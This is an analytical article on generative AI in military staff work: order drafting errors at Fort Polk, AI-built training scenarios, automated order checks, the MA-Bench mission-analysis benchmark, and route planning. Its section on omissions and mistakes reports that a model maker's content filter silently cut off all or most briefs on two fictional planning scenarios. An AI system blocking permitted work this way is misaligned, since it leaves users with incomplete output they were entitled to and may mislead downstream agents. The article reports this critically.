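Lajeunesse and colleagues name four kinds of error in the models' output: wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines, plausibly named control measures that were not in the original order, and time and distance calculations that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. They warn that any one of these in a published order could cause fratricide, a missed linkup or a loss of synchronization. The British battle group lost both its tank companies because a line and a time were missing, which suggests that the warning is not exaggerated.

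These findings don't fit well with the captains' description of the drafting tool as having "preserved and formalized command thought", because the tool also made up a phase line. Most likely, the drafts were faithful in most places and wrong in a few, but the article gives no error count. Four errors across three orders would be impressive, while forty in each would mean that the section chiefs spent much of their ten hours on repairs.

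Small error rates add up over a long document. Suppose that an order contains 400 checkable details, such as names, lines and times, and that the model gets each one right 99% of the time. The draft will then contain about four errors on average. If errors are independent, the chance of a draft with none is

0.99^400 ≈ 0.02,

or one in fifty. At 99.9% the chance rises to about two in three. The figures are invented, and real errors cluster, because a model that has misnamed a line once tends to go on misnaming it. Still, a staff that wants to know how long to set aside for checking needs to know which of these cases it is in.

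According to the captains, section chiefs caught the errors because they refused to treat AI output as validated, and this "reflected training and discipline, not luck". Their evidence cannot establish this, because they list only the errors that somebody noticed. All four kinds are visible on the page, and none is an omission, such as a task from the division's order that never reached the draft. Either the model left nothing out of three brigade orders, which would be remarkable, or it left something out and nobody noticed.

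The rotation had no control group, and the people who judged the tools had also run them. One of the three captains was the brigade's innovation officer. To their credit, they are candid about the failures, but they could not know how the same staff would have done that week without the models. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a simple comparison at the Army's Command and General Staff College, where instructors set 14 students working by hand against two with AI agents, though on mission analysis rather than orders. For orders, an even simpler study would do. A brigade could keep the transcript, the first draft and the signed order, and officers from another unit could mark up all three and count the errors the model made, the ones the staff removed, and the ones that went out to the battalions.

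### Orders written for training

Training offers a better chance to measure how well a model drafts orders, because an expert has often already written an order for the same operation. Army University has a small team that writes fictional wars for its courses, with terrain, an enemy, a backstory and a nested set of orders from joint task force down to brigade. Writing these scenarios is slow, and the team has to revise them whenever doctrine or equipment changes.

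In *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios*, Hans, Ustun and colleagues (2025), from the University of Southern California and the Command and General Staff College, tried to automate part of writing a training scenario. They split a scenario into interdependent blocks of information, such as each unit's purpose, the obstacles on the map, the planned responses to events, and every unit's position over time. They then color-coded the blocks by how much human involvement each needs. A model may produce a green block alone if its inputs are correct, a person must verify an orange one, and for a purple one the person decides while the model suggests options.

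An orchestrator agent running on GPT-4o queries helper agents, each of which can search only the documents for its own block. To estimate where a division will be on the third day of a five-day move, the orchestrator looks up the division's purpose and last position, checks whether any planned trigger applies, and infers a destination. It then queries the map helper for possible routes, picks one, and estimates how far the division will have traveled along it. The positions go into the next block, the part of the operation order that describes how the units will move and maneuver.

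When the team described terrain to the models in words, the models misread layouts, confused directions and failed to relate the terrain to movement across it. Detailed map images worked no better because they contained too many irrelevant features. The map helper therefore draws a simplified picture for each question, showing only the relevant units, lines and obstacles, and reduces the terrain to a network of waypoints.

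To evaluate the system, Hans and colleagues printed one generated passage beside the expert's passage from a corps order. They concluded that the system performed particularly well on this kind of text, but they did not score either passage or list the differences. A line-by-line reading is less encouraging. In both passages the corps attacks eastward, and the expert's text implies that the phase lines run west to east in alphabetical order, from APPLE to GRAPE.

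| | Expert's order | Generated order |
|---|---|---|
| 25th Infantry Division | Is the main effort. Attacks from APPLE, crosses a river at BANANA and seizes two objectives along DATE. | Advances to positions west of APPLE, "facilitating the seizure" of the two objectives. No river crossing. |
| 3rd Division | Attacks from BANANA to DATE, fights the enemy's 164 BCG and seizes objective JAGUARS. | Moves to attack positions along FIG. No mention of JAGUARS. |
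| 1st Armored Division | Starts moving around day 16, to pass through the leading divisions around day 18. | Starts moving, with no date, and fights 164 BCG. |
| Strikes deep in the enemy's area | Move east in three steps, each tied to the advance of friendly troops. | Begin between CHERRY and GRAPE and slowly shift east. |

The generated order assigns no unit to seize the two objectives. It mentions a main effort without naming the unit, and it omits the river crossing, which is among the most dangerous things a division can do. It also stations the 3rd Division along FIG while the corps strikes targets between CHERRY and GRAPE. On the expert's map, FIG lies between those two lines, so friendly troops would be waiting inside the strike area. The expert avoided this by moving the strikes forward each time the troops crossed a line, but the generated order leaves out those conditions.

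Yet the passage reads smoothly, and every unit, objective, lane and route it names also appears in the expert's version. It even includes some explanation, describing one maneuver as "critical" and some operations as "crucial". A student who had not seen the original might find little wrong with it.

Hans and colleagues had classed this section of the order as green, fit for a model to write alone. Their example supports a rating of at least orange. The inputs may be partly at fault, because green assumes they are correct, and the unit positions were model estimates that a person was meant to verify. The paper does not report whether anyone did. GPT-4o is also more than two years old, and a current model may do much better. This would be easy to test by comparing a new draft with the expert's existing text.

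The staff college has gone further and used an AI agent as the headquarters above its students. For two weeks, 61 students acted as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division while the agent supplied corps-level updates, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026). A single Medical Service officer with little background in targeting or intelligence collection ran the corps cell. When the instructors put a neighboring division twelve hours behind schedule, the agent responded with two new intelligence questions about the gap that might open between the units. That is a good exercise prompt, and an overworked instructor could easily have missed it.

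The summaries also grew, from rarely more than three pages in earlier years to an average of 20. They now included an updated commander's intent, which the Fort Polk brigade refused to let a model write. By the third day the staff were feeding the agent's own summaries back to it, and it used them to project the enemy's movements five days ahead. Thad Weist, the instructor who wrote the article, presents the extra depth as a gain but also warns of voluminous, shallow products and of plausible errors in damage reports. He gives no error count. When summaries are reused as source material, an error in one day's summary is treated as fact the next day, and an officer from outside the field is poorly placed to stop it. The U.S. Army Special Warfare Center and School's rule for AI-made exercise material, "AI outputs are drafts. Humans remain the release authority," would at least slow the spread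 of such errors.

### What software can check

Staffs already check an order for contradictions before the commander signs it. Part of this check is comparing the order with those of other headquarters, which Marine Corps University's *7-40 Crosswalk* calls an orders crosswalk. Much of this checking is matching names, places and times, and conventional software can do some of it.

Farm robots provide a precedent. In *One For All* (2025), a language model writes a mission plan for a group of agricultural robots, and ordinary software checks the plan against a fixed schema that defines which elements a plan may contain and how they fit together. The software rejects malformed plans, but it cannot detect a well-formed plan that sends a robot to the wrong field.

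The mission at Aldin shows how this would work for an order. Suppose that 2nd Brigade's plans officer says this into his headset:

> First Battalion leaves Elm at 0330, crosses the ford at 0600 and clears the east bank out to phase line Ash. Second Battalion waits west of Oak until 0730, then crosses the bridge on foot and secures the far end. Third Battalion's tanks follow, but only after the engineers tell us the bridge will carry them.

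The model returns this for paragraph 3:

> 1st Battalion departs assembly area ELM at 0330, crosses the river at the ford at 0600 and clears the east bank to phase line ALDER. 2nd Battalion remains west of phase line OAK until 0730, then crosses the Aldin bridge dismounted and secures its eastern end. 3rd Battalion follows 2nd Battalion across the bridge with its tanks.

One of the draft's two errors is phase line ALDER, which does not exist. The other phase lines are also named after trees, so a tired officer may miss the error. The approved list, taken from the map overlay, contains ELM, OAK and ASH, and software can easily flag any control measure that is not on it.

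A program can also test sequence. Number the control measures from west to east, with n(ELM) = 0, n(OAK) = 1 and n(ASH) = 2. If the draft sends an attacking unit to lines L1, L2, L3 and so on, in that order, the program checks that

n(L1) < n(L2) < n(L3) < …

A draft that had 1st Battalion clear to ASH and then advance to OAK would fail, because 2 is greater than 1.

The other error is in the last sentence, which omits the engineers' check of the bridge. The names and sequence in that sentence are correct, and it gives no times. If 3rd Battalion follows it, the bridge may collapse under the first tank. Only someone who knows what the plans officer said, or who realizes independently that the bridge needs checking, will notice the omission.

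The same division runs through the four kinds of error from Fort Polk. The last row adds the dropped condition from the Aldin example:

| Error | What software can compare | What still needs an officer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit designation | Unit names with the brigade's list of its units | A real battalion that has another battalion's task |
| Invented control measure | Names with the approved list | A real line in the wrong place, or a new one the staff meant to add |
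| Inverted phase lines | The sequence in each unit's tasks with the sequence on the map | A planned withdrawal, which reverses the sequence on purpose |
| Time off by 30 to 60 minutes | The stated time with a fresh calculation from distance and speed | Whether the assumed speed suits the road and the night |
| Dropped condition | Words such as "unless" and "not before" in the transcript with the draft | Whether the condition survives in other words |

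Software could therefore have caught some errors of each kind the captains reported, probably including most of the invented names. It would have helped little with the generated training order, because the units and objectives in it were all real and the errors were in who did what and when.

These checks also depend on the approved list being current. If the staff renames ASH at hour fourteen and nobody updates the list, the program will flag the correct draft and pass the outdated one. The captains' demand for a single authoritative version applies to the list too.

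Researchers have also tried to automate the harder comparison. *As You Wish* (2026), another paper on farm robots, has a language model translate the mission into linear temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about order in time, while the plan is being written. The condition at Aldin would read roughly "no tank on the bridge until the engineers have cleared it", and a checker could test the draft against that. But a model also writes the formula, and if it overlooks the plans officer's last clause, as the drafting model did, the checker will miss the omission. An officer can guard against this by reading the formulas, or a plain-English version of them, which are much shorter than the order.

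The plans officer may miss a lost condition, even though he is the obvious person to look for it. He knows what he said, so he is the person most likely to read the engineers into a sentence that no longer mentions them. The battalion commander has only the written order to go on. When he briefs it back to the brigade and describes his tanks rolling onto the bridge right behind 2nd Battalion, the plans officer has a good chance of noticing that the engineers are missing.

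## What does a model miss when it analyses a mission?

Generative models leave out about half of what expert planners look for in a mission analysis. They report what the documents state fairly well, but are much weaker at working out what the documents only imply, such as which decisions the commander will face and what he will need to know before making them. Nobody has yet given human staffs the same test, so it is unclear whether officers would do better.

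The fullest evidence comes from the benchmark *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., October 2026), which tested twenty models on ten invented crises and marked their analyses against 1,257 requirements written by planning experts. All but one of the researchers work for Scale AI, the company that leads Thunderforge.

### Ten crises and 1,257 requirements

Each crisis is fictional but takes place in real countries. The model receives a packet of ten to twelve documents of the kind a joint headquarters would get, including an initiating order, intelligence summaries, lists of forces, a country study, legal annexes and the commander's first guidance. Packets range from about 36,000 to about 243,000 characters, or very roughly 6,000 to 40,000 words. Some reports are unconfirmed and some figures disagree, and a model earns credit for identifying these problems. The packets contain only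 text, so the scores don't cover map reading, which other benchmarks test.

In one scenario, Gulf Guardian, the US president has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to stop the killing of civilians, after Russia and China vetoed a UN resolution. The staff must also prepare plans for regime change, but nobody may carry them out until the national leadership decides. A sound analysis keeps the no-fly zone separate from these plans, because any hint of regime change would support the claim that protecting civilians is a pretext for invasion.

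The experts turned points like this into yes-or-no questions, between 74 and 170 per scenario. They labeled 400 questions as covering points stated outright in one document, 406 as needing several facts put together, and 451 as covering planning judgments that a reader has to infer. Most check for something a good brief should contain, and the other 157 check for a specific mistake, such as reporting an intelligence assessment of moderate confidence as a confirmed fact.

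Every model got the same instructions, which listed twelve parts of the analysis to cover and set a 3,000-word limit. Software discarded anything beyond the limit. Most models wrote three briefs per scenario, to reduce the effect of random variation between drafts. Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, then marked each brief. It was given the brief and the requirements but not the packet.

### How the score works

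Each requirement has a weight. A critically important point is worth 9, an important one 5 and a slightly important one 2. A mistake costs 5 points, or 9 if it is critical. The score is

S = [Σ w(i) a(i) − Σ |w(j)| b(j)] / Σ w(i).

Here i stands for a point the brief should contain, and j for a listed mistake. Each point has a weight w(i), and a(i) is 1 if the brief contains the point and 0 if not. Each mistake has a negative weight w(j), |w(j)| is that weight without its minus sign, and b(j) is 1 if the brief makes the mistake and 0 if not. A perfect brief scores 1, an empty one scores 0, and one with enough mistakes can score below 0.

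Suppose the experts had written seven requirements for 2nd Brigade's attack at Aldin, and a model's brief did as follows:

| Requirement | Weight | The model's brief |
|---|---|---|
| States that the division needs the bridge to cross the river | +9 | Yes |
| Finds the implied task of checking whether the bridge will carry a tank | +9 | No |
| Identifies the ford upstream as another way across | +5 | Yes |
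| Asks when the enemy's tank reserve could reach the bridge, so the commander can decide when to send his own tanks | +5 | No |
| Notes that the attack starts in the dark | +2 | Yes |
| Mistake: treats an unconfirmed report that the ford is shallow as fact | −5 | Makes it |
| Mistake: ignores the division's ban on shelling the town | −9 | Avoids it |

The positive weights add up to 30. The brief earns 9 + 5 + 2 = 16 points and loses 5, so

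S = (16 − 5) / 30 ≈ 0.37.

The researchers also report the simple share of items that a brief gets right, counting an avoided mistake as a success. Here that share is four out of seven, or 57%.

A better brief that gets everything right except the bridge check would score 21/30 = 0.70, higher than any model scored in the main test, but the brigade could still lose its first tank in the river. The score is reasonable for comparing models, but an officer cannot use it to judge whether a particular brief is safe to use.

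### What the models found and missed

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of items right and scored 0.574. Grok 4.6 followed with 0.540 and Claude Opus 5 with 0.514. The weakest, Gemma 4 31B, got 38% right and scored 0.302. Ten scenarios are too few to rank models with similar scores, since each score has a margin of about 0.08 either way, but the gap between top and bottom is real. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also gave five models more computation to reason with, raising their reasoning effort from low to high, but scores changed by at most 0.08 and did not always rise.

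Taken together, the briefs from the sixteen main models contained 58% of the required points that a single document states, 49% of those that combine several facts, and 33% of the inferred judgments. The share fell in that order for every model. The pooled figures leave out four smaller models from the same families, which were included for comparison.

The labels behind these figures are not always convincing. The paper's example of an inferred judgment is the need to keep the protection of Cuban civilians separate from regime change, but the staff's packet includes an instruction to separate them "in fact and in perception". If other stated points were also labelled as inferred, the models' true rate on inferred points may be lower than 33%.

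The 58% is more surprising, because the model had been given those facts. The 3,000-word limit is part of the explanation. The longest list of requirements has 170 items, which leaves fewer than 20 words for each, so a model has to choose what to include, and perhaps nobody could fit everything in. Without the limit, scores rose by about 0.10 on average, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first with 0.699. GPT-6 Astra gained 0.078 by writing three times as much.

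So the models had found some of the missing points but left them out of the brief. A staff could first ask for a long, unpolished list and have officers choose what goes into the brief, though the officers would then have to read about 7,000 words.

The results by part of the analysis show where a model helps most. The examples below again come from Aldin:

| Part of the analysis | Required points found | Example |
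|---|---|---|
| Constraints and restraints | 71.9% | The brigade must not shell the town. |
| Higher headquarters' mission and intent | 66.2% | The division wants to cross the river. |
| Restated mission | 54.9% | 2nd Brigade attacks at 0600 Wednesday to seize the bridge. |
| Known facts | 49.0% | An enemy company holds the east bank. |
| Environment and threat | 47.5% | The enemy's most dangerous option is to counterattack with tanks. |
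| Risk | 45.8% | The enemy may blow up the bridge first. |
| Assumptions | 42.3% | Trucks will still be able to use the ford on Wednesday. |
| Specified, implied and essential tasks | 41.5% | Find out whether the bridge will carry a tank. |
| Forces and resources | 40.9% | The brigade has fuel for 24 hours. |
| Objectives and criteria for comparing courses of action | 39.1% | Prefer a plan that still works if the enemy destroys the bridge. |
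| Decision points and areas to watch | 38.0% | By 0700 the commander must choose where his tanks cross. |
| Commander's critical information requirements | 30.7% | Has the enemy's reserve started moving? If so, the tanks cross early. |

A model can largely carry over the items at the top of the table from the order, but those near the bottom depend on imagining the operation under way. One of these is the critical information requirement, a question whose answer the commander needs for a particular decision. In one Gulf Guardian brief, Claude Opus 5 sensibly asked whether the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* and its escorts would be available. The brief failed on this item because the model did not also ask whether the plans for operations ashore were ready, or tie the question to the recommendation the commander would have to make to the national leadership.

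The word limit distorts some rows of the table. The software cut off the endings of 255 of the 540 briefs because they ran past 3,000 words. The instructions listed facts, forces and criteria last, so some of the points missing from those rows were probably in the lost text. The limit does not explain the poor results on information requirements, which came fifth on the list, because the models found only 28% of them even in the 285 uncut briefs.

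### Omissions and mistakes

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted the judge's explanations by keyword to find out how briefs fail. In 60% of failures, the brief left out the point. The point was incomplete in another 8%, in the wrong part of the brief in under 3%, and incorrect or unsupported in fewer than 2%. The keyword sort left the remaining 28% unclassified.

Omissions can be hard for a reader to notice. The Gulf Guardian packet names seven governments that have offered help or might take in refugees. The same Opus 5 brief mentions "willing regional partners" and cites the right paragraph three times, but names none of them. An officer relying on the brief would not know which embassies to call, and checking the citations would not reveal the problem. Another brief by the same model on the same packet lists all seven, so running a model several times and merging the results might recover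 some of the missing information.

The study leaves the rate of hallucination unknown, so the 60% figure does not mean that invented facts are rare. MA-Bench mainly detects omissions, because most of its requirements are for a brief to contain something. The judge had no packet to compare with the brief, so it could catch a false statement only if the experts had foreseen it. An invented phase line, like the one a model produced at Fort Polk, would probably not have changed the score.

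The models also made mistakes that the experts had foreseen, averaging three to five per brief, of which about two were critical. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest but came fifth in overall score, so a headquarters that cares more about false statements than about gaps might prefer it to the top-scoring model. The mistakes were most common in the section on known facts, where the models made 44% of those the experts had foreseen for that section. In a typical case, an intelligence report links an attack to an Iranian proxy with moderate confidence, and the brief lists the link as a fact. Later planners then have no reason to keep checking it.

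Claude Fable 5.1 had a different problem. Its maker's content filter cut off all five of its briefs on one scenario, Jagged Anvil, and four of five on another, Pacific Harrier. The text stopped mid-sentence with no refusal message. The researchers graded these fragments as they stood, so the model scored 0.428. Without them it would have scored 0.510, about level with Opus 5. An officer would notice that a brief was cut off and could switch to another model if one were available, but an agent that takes the brief as input for its next step might continue with the incomplete text.

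### How far to trust the scores

Since a language model did the marking, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared it with four qualified planners, who each marked the same 19 requirements on ten briefs. On 26 of these 190 verdicts the planners split two against two. On the other 164, the judge agreed with their majority 78% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck. The majority failed 66% of the items and the judge failed 57%, so two graders marking at random at those rates would agree on

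0.66 × 0.57 + 0.34 × 0.43 ≈ 0.52

of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, is the share of the possible agreement beyond luck that the graders achieve:

κ = (0.78 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.54.

The planners agreed with one another at only 0.42 on a version of kappa for several graders, so the judge was about as consistent as another planner. But the planners often disagreed about whether a brief met a requirement, even when the requirement was written out for them. This makes a figure like 62% less reliable than it looks.

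The count of mistakes is even less certain. In the 22 sampled verdicts about critical mistakes, a majority of planners found the mistake in 9% of cases, while the judge found it in 45%. Some graders were confused by the inverted wording of these items, in which "pass" means that the brief made the mistake. The researchers corrected thirteen items before the main test but did not repeat the comparison with planners afterward, so the true number of mistakes per brief may be well below three to five.

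A larger gap is that the study has no human-written briefs for comparison. The researchers estimate that a planning team would need a week or more to write one, and they used their experts' time on the requirements instead. Without a human score, it is unclear whether 62% is worse than a good staff would score or better than most would.

Older studies suggest that human planners also leave out a great deal. In *Planning in the Special Forces Operational Detachment Alpha*, Morrison, Smith and colleagues (1995) studied small Special Forces teams planning 14 missions at Fort Polk. The training center's observers considered mission analysis a weakness in eight of the missions. The teams listed 110 implied tasks, of which the researchers could classify 93. Only 14% of those 93 came from real analysis of the mission. The rest included reworded orders, routine chores such as "Pack resupply bundle",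 and entries that were not tasks, such as "How long do we stay on the ground?"

*Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research* (Fallesen, 1993) reviewed two decades of studies and found staffs that failed to verify assumptions or consider important features of the battlefield. In one Army training program, more than 60% of units produced unsatisfactory plans. More recently, the U.S. Army has complained that staffs rush through mission analysis to get to courses of action, although its planning manual proposes spending 30% of the available time on it.

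These observations are mostly more than thirty years old and use other standards, so they are not comparable with the models' scores. But they make it unlikely that a human staff would score close to 100%. Planners would learn more from testing even two or three human teams on a few of the packets than from testing another ten models.

Scale AI has several interests in the outcome. It sells planning agents to American commands, and a test on which plain models do poorly helps to sell systems built around those models. Its chief executive said in Axios' *Scale AI CEO Jason Droege pushes "reliability" reality* (2026) that AI is often too unreliable for mission-critical work. Scale AI says it also builds evaluations for leading model developers. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta, whose model came first on the test, bought a 49% nonvoting stake in the company in 2025.

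None of this appears to have determined the ranking. A judge model from Google also ranked Muse Spark first, and the researchers have released the packets, requirements and verdicts for anyone to check. The study did not score Thunderforge's own agents, since it tested only models that received the whole packet in one prompt. The 36% time saving with no loss of quality that *Media Monitor* reports could still be real. It would be consistent with MA-Bench if the human control groups also missed a lot, or if officers filled in what the software left out.

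The results are also becoming outdated. Scale Labs, the company's leaderboard site, already ranks Gemini 4 and GPT-6.1 Sol, neither of which was tested on MA-Bench. Newer models will probably score higher, but some of the gain may be hard to interpret because developers can now train on the released packets and requirements.

### Two students against fourteen

The experiment at the Command and General Staff College included a comparison with humans, which MA-Bench lacks, but it was very small. Small Wars Journal reports that 14 students did a mission analysis the usual way while two others built AI agents to do the same job. One agent read the order, its annexes and doctrine, and drafted lists of tasks, facts, assumptions and risks. Another handled intelligence. A third combined their work into a timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and criteria for comparing courses of action,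 and a fourth turned everything into slides.

The article gives the human staff's time as about five hours, although the parts it lists (four and a half hours of analysis, half an hour on slides and half an hour of rehearsal) add up to five and a half. The pair with agents took two hours, including an hour setting up the agents. The saving in labor is much larger than the saving in time, since fourteen people working for five hours is 70 person-hours, compared with four for the pair.

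The two products were not equal, however. The instructor Thad Weist and a student, Skyler Kepley, report that the AI brief reached 60% "equivalence" to the human one, or 90% without the slides that depend heavily on graphics. The intelligence section got only 30%, because the agents could describe maps and diagrams but not draw them. These numbers fit together if graphics-heavy slides made up half of the brief and also scored 30%:

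0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%.

Weist and Kepley define 100% as an exact match with the human product. This is an odd target because improving on the human product should lower the score, and they thought the agents' problem and mission statements were clearer than the students'. The AI brief would also have lost no points for overlooking an implied task if the students had overlooked it too. Weist and Kepley do not report who assigned the percentages, or whether the scorers knew which team had produced which slides.

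The AI brief also lacked risk assessments. For a commander, a brief without them can hardly be 90% of a mission analysis, so the scale must have given them little weight. Weist and Kepley blame gaps in the agents' instructions, even though listing risks was part of the first agent's job. The agent that made the slides could not have added the missing assessments, because it saw only the other agents' products and not the original order.

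A single trial with two students, run and written up by people at the college, is weak evidence. The agents also used models of the GPT-4.1 class, which are well behind those in MA-Bench. The time saving is still believable. The comparison would be stronger if outside planners listed the requirements in advance and marked both briefs against them without knowing which team wrote which. The AI team's time should also include the time an officer takes to find and fill the gaps.

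### How an omission reaches the order

Mission analysis comes early, and the staff builds almost everything else on it. The U.S. Army's *MDMP & Risk* points out that in this step the staff produces the problem statement, the first risk estimate and the criteria for judging courses of action, and that all three contain nearly the same information in different formats. A risk that the model misses is therefore likely to be missing from all three.

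Suppose a model drafts the mission analysis at Aldin and leaves out the task of checking whether the bridge will carry a tank. The operations officer reads the draft, finds nothing wrong and approves it. The second warning order then goes out without the task, and the reconnaissance troops leave without an engineer who could measure the bridge.

Next, the staff compares its two courses of action. Since nobody has listed a weak bridge as a risk, no criterion favors a plan that doesn't depend on the bridge. The staff chooses to rush the bridge because that is faster than the detour by the ford. During the war game, the staff moves the tanks across the bridge on a map, which doesn't test whether the bridge can carry them. The plans officer then talks through the chosen plan, a model writes the order from the transcript, and an officer checks the order against the transcript. The two match, but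 both omit the engineers because the plans officer never mentioned them.

That makes this omission harder to catch than the one in the drafted order, where the model dropped a condition that the plans officer had stated and the transcript still contained. No record lists the tasks missing here, so reviewers would have to work them out for themselves. Experiments could test whether busy reviewers do so.

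The brigade has one more chance to catch the omission, because 3rd Battalion will analyze its own mission when it receives the order. A tank officer who reads that his company is to cross a road bridge may well ask how much weight it can bear. But if the battalion has the same model draft its mission analysis from the same documents, the question may not come up there either. Using a different model is only a partial safeguard, since every model in MA-Bench was weakest on the judgments that nobody had written down.

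A brigade can lower the risk by having the engineer officer write down the implied tasks he sees in the division's order before he opens the model's list. This takes a few minutes, and he is the person on the staff most likely to think of the bridge.

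## Can a generative model plan a route?

A generative model can draw a valid route across a small, complete map, but ordinary route software finds the best route every time and handles far larger maps. The model is more useful for turning an officer's request into the inputs that software needs. Most errors are then in a few lines that an officer can read. The commander has to supply one of those inputs, the amount of risk worth taking to save time.

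### How a solver finds the best route

Route software represents the ground as a graph, a set of points joined by links. On a road network, the points are junctions. Across open country, the software can lay a grid over the map and link each square to its neighbors. Each link has a weight, such as the minutes it takes to drive.

Many route solvers build on an algorithm that Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. Suppose 2nd Brigade at Aldin wants to send supply trucks from its depot to assembly area ELM. The depot is 15 minutes from a village, 20 from the quarry and 35 from a farm. The quarry is 10 minutes from the farm and 50 from ELM, and the farm is 25 minutes from ELM. The algorithm starts at the depot with a time of zero. It then repeatedly takes the nearest place it has not yet settled, fixes the time for that place, and checks whether going through it gives a quicker way to the places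 next to it:

| Place settled | Minutes from depot | What the algorithm learns |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | 0 | Village 15, quarry 20, farm 35 |
| Village | 15 | Nothing new |
| Quarry | 20 | Farm drops from 35 to 30; ELM is 70 |
| Farm | 30 | ELM drops from 70 to 55 |
| ELM | 55 | Finished |

The best route runs through the quarry and the farm. No later step can improve a settled time, because every unexplored path starts with a longer drive and no link has a negative travel time.

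Another algorithm, A*, gets the same answer with less searching. For each point n it adds the time taken so far, g(n), to an estimate of the time remaining, h(n), and explores the point with the lowest total first:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

Alabbasi, Ghourab and Alhussein (2026) explain in *LLM-Aided A\* Search in Non-Geometric Network Graphs* that A\* is certain to return the best path if h, the estimate of the remaining travel time, is never too high. The time needed to cover the straight-line distance at the trucks' top speed is never too high, since no road is shorter than a straight line. If the village lies in the wrong direction and its estimate is 45 minutes, adding the 15 minutes needed to reach it gives a total of 60, so A\* finds the 55-minute route without exploring beyond the village. On a map with 100,000 junctions, this avoids a lot of computation.

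### Adding risk

The quickest road may also be the one the enemy watches. Suppose the intelligence section estimates, for each leg i of a route, the chance p(i) that the enemy attacks the column there. The column gets through untouched only if it gets through every leg, so the risk for the whole route is

R = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn).

Two legs with attack risks of 5% and 3% give a combined risk of 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.0785, or just under 8%. Adding the percentages gives nearly the same answer here, but it overstates the risk on long or dangerous routes. For ten legs at 10% each, adding gives 100%, while the true figure is 65%.

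Dijkstra's algorithm adds weights along a route, whereas this formula multiplies probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that the solver can minimize. If each leg has the weight −log(1 − p), the route with the smallest total is the safest. With natural logarithms, the two legs above have weights of 0.0513 and 0.0305, which add up to 0.0818. Converting back gives 1 − e^(−0.0818) = 0.0785, as before.

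The formula assumes that the legs are independent. If one enemy drone team covers both legs, a quiet first leg suggests that the team may be elsewhere, so the real risk for the whole route is lower than the formula gives.

A staff usually cares about both time and risk. Say route A takes 60 minutes with an 8% risk, and route B takes 120 minutes with a 2% risk. One way to compare them is

cost = minutes + w × risk in percentage points,

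where w is the number of extra minutes worth spending to cut the risk by one point. Route A then costs 60 + 8w and route B costs 120 + 2w. They tie when 6w = 60, so w = 10.

| w | Route A | Route B | Solver's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 130 | A |
| 10 | 140 | 140 | Tie |
| 20 | 220 | 160 | B |

(To add up risk leg by leg, the solver would use −100 × ln(1 − p) instead of percentage points. That moves the tie to about 9.5, a difference nobody would notice in practice.)

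The value of w depends on what the trucks carry, what happens if they arrive late, and how many the brigade can do without, none of which can be read from the map. In the Army's process, the commander states how much risk to accept when he approves a course of action, so he should set w. A logistics officer who leaves the software's default value in place makes that decision for him, probably without realizing it.

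With a single w, the solver can also miss a good option. Suppose route C takes 95 minutes with a 5% risk. It beats A only if w is above 11.7 and beats B only if w is below 8.3, so the solver will never choose it. But if the trucks must arrive within 100 minutes, B is too slow and C is clearly safer than A. A staff can avoid this by asking the solver for the safest route within a time limit, or for every route that no other route beats on both time and risk. The second request lets the commander compare A, B and C on the map and pick one, which is easier than choosing a value for w.

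### A column takes up road

The times so far are for a single truck. A column of 60 vehicles at 100-meter spacing is about 6 km long. At 30 km/h it needs

6 km ÷ 30 km/h = 0.2 hours = 12 minutes

to pass any point, so on route A the last truck arrives 72 minutes after the first one leaves. The order for Aldin requires all vehicles to refuel at ELM by 0200 on Wednesday. Even if refueling took no time, the first truck would have to leave by 0048 on route A, or by 2348 on Tuesday on route B.

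Speed affects both how long the route takes to drive and how long the column takes to pass a point. At 20 km/h, route A takes 90 minutes and the column takes 18 minutes to pass, so the last truck arrives 108 minutes after the first truck leaves. A narrow point can cause a longer delay. If the trucks have to cross a ford one at a time, and each takes a minute, the column needs an hour to cross.

Other units have to wait too. If the artillery reaches a crossroads ten minutes after the first supply truck, the last supply trucks are still crossing. A solver that treats each column as a point will not find this conflict, so the staff needs software that reserves a stretch of road for a period of time.

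The time and distance calculations for a route are simple arithmetic, and a spreadsheet gets them right. The Fort Polk drafts contained time and distance errors of up to an hour, which is a good reason to have a model call a calculator for this work.

### The model draws the route

The simplest design is to describe the ground to a language model and ask for a route. Early results were poor. In *Can LLMs plan paths in the real world?*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, Gemini and the small model Mistral 7B for directions from a university parking deck in Virginia. They compared the answers with the navigation app Waze and walked the campus routes to check whether the landmarks were real. For one suburban trip, Gemini's directions covered 6 miles of road and left gaps totaling 28 miles. Mistral's directions for the same trip ended at an address that does not exist, in a town about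 50 miles from the destination. None of the models gave directions that reached the rural destination.

The prompts contained no map, so the test mostly measured what the models had picked up about Virginia's roads in training. No staff would plan that way now. A fairer test gives the model the whole map, as Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *GridRoute*, did. They described square grids in words, with the position of each obstacle, and asked for a path that moved one square at a time and never diagonally. The table gives the share of valid routes, with the share that were also the shortest possible in brackets:

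| Model and prompt | 10 × 10 grid | 20 × 20 | 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain request | 76% (63%) | 61% (48%) | 62% (52%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told to work step by step | 84% (77%) | 75% (64%) | 69% (64%) |
| DeepSeek-V3, plain request | 48% (47%) | 26% (26%) | 11% (10%) |
| DeepSeek-V3, told to follow Dijkstra's algorithm | 81% (79%) | 69% (69%) | 73% (72%) |

Describing Dijkstra's algorithm in the prompt greatly improved DeepSeek-V3's performance on the largest grid, but more than a quarter of its routes were still invalid. A short program that follows the same description makes no such mistakes, and Li and colleagues used one to produce their answer key. The larger models' remaining errors were mostly paths that ran through an obstacle.

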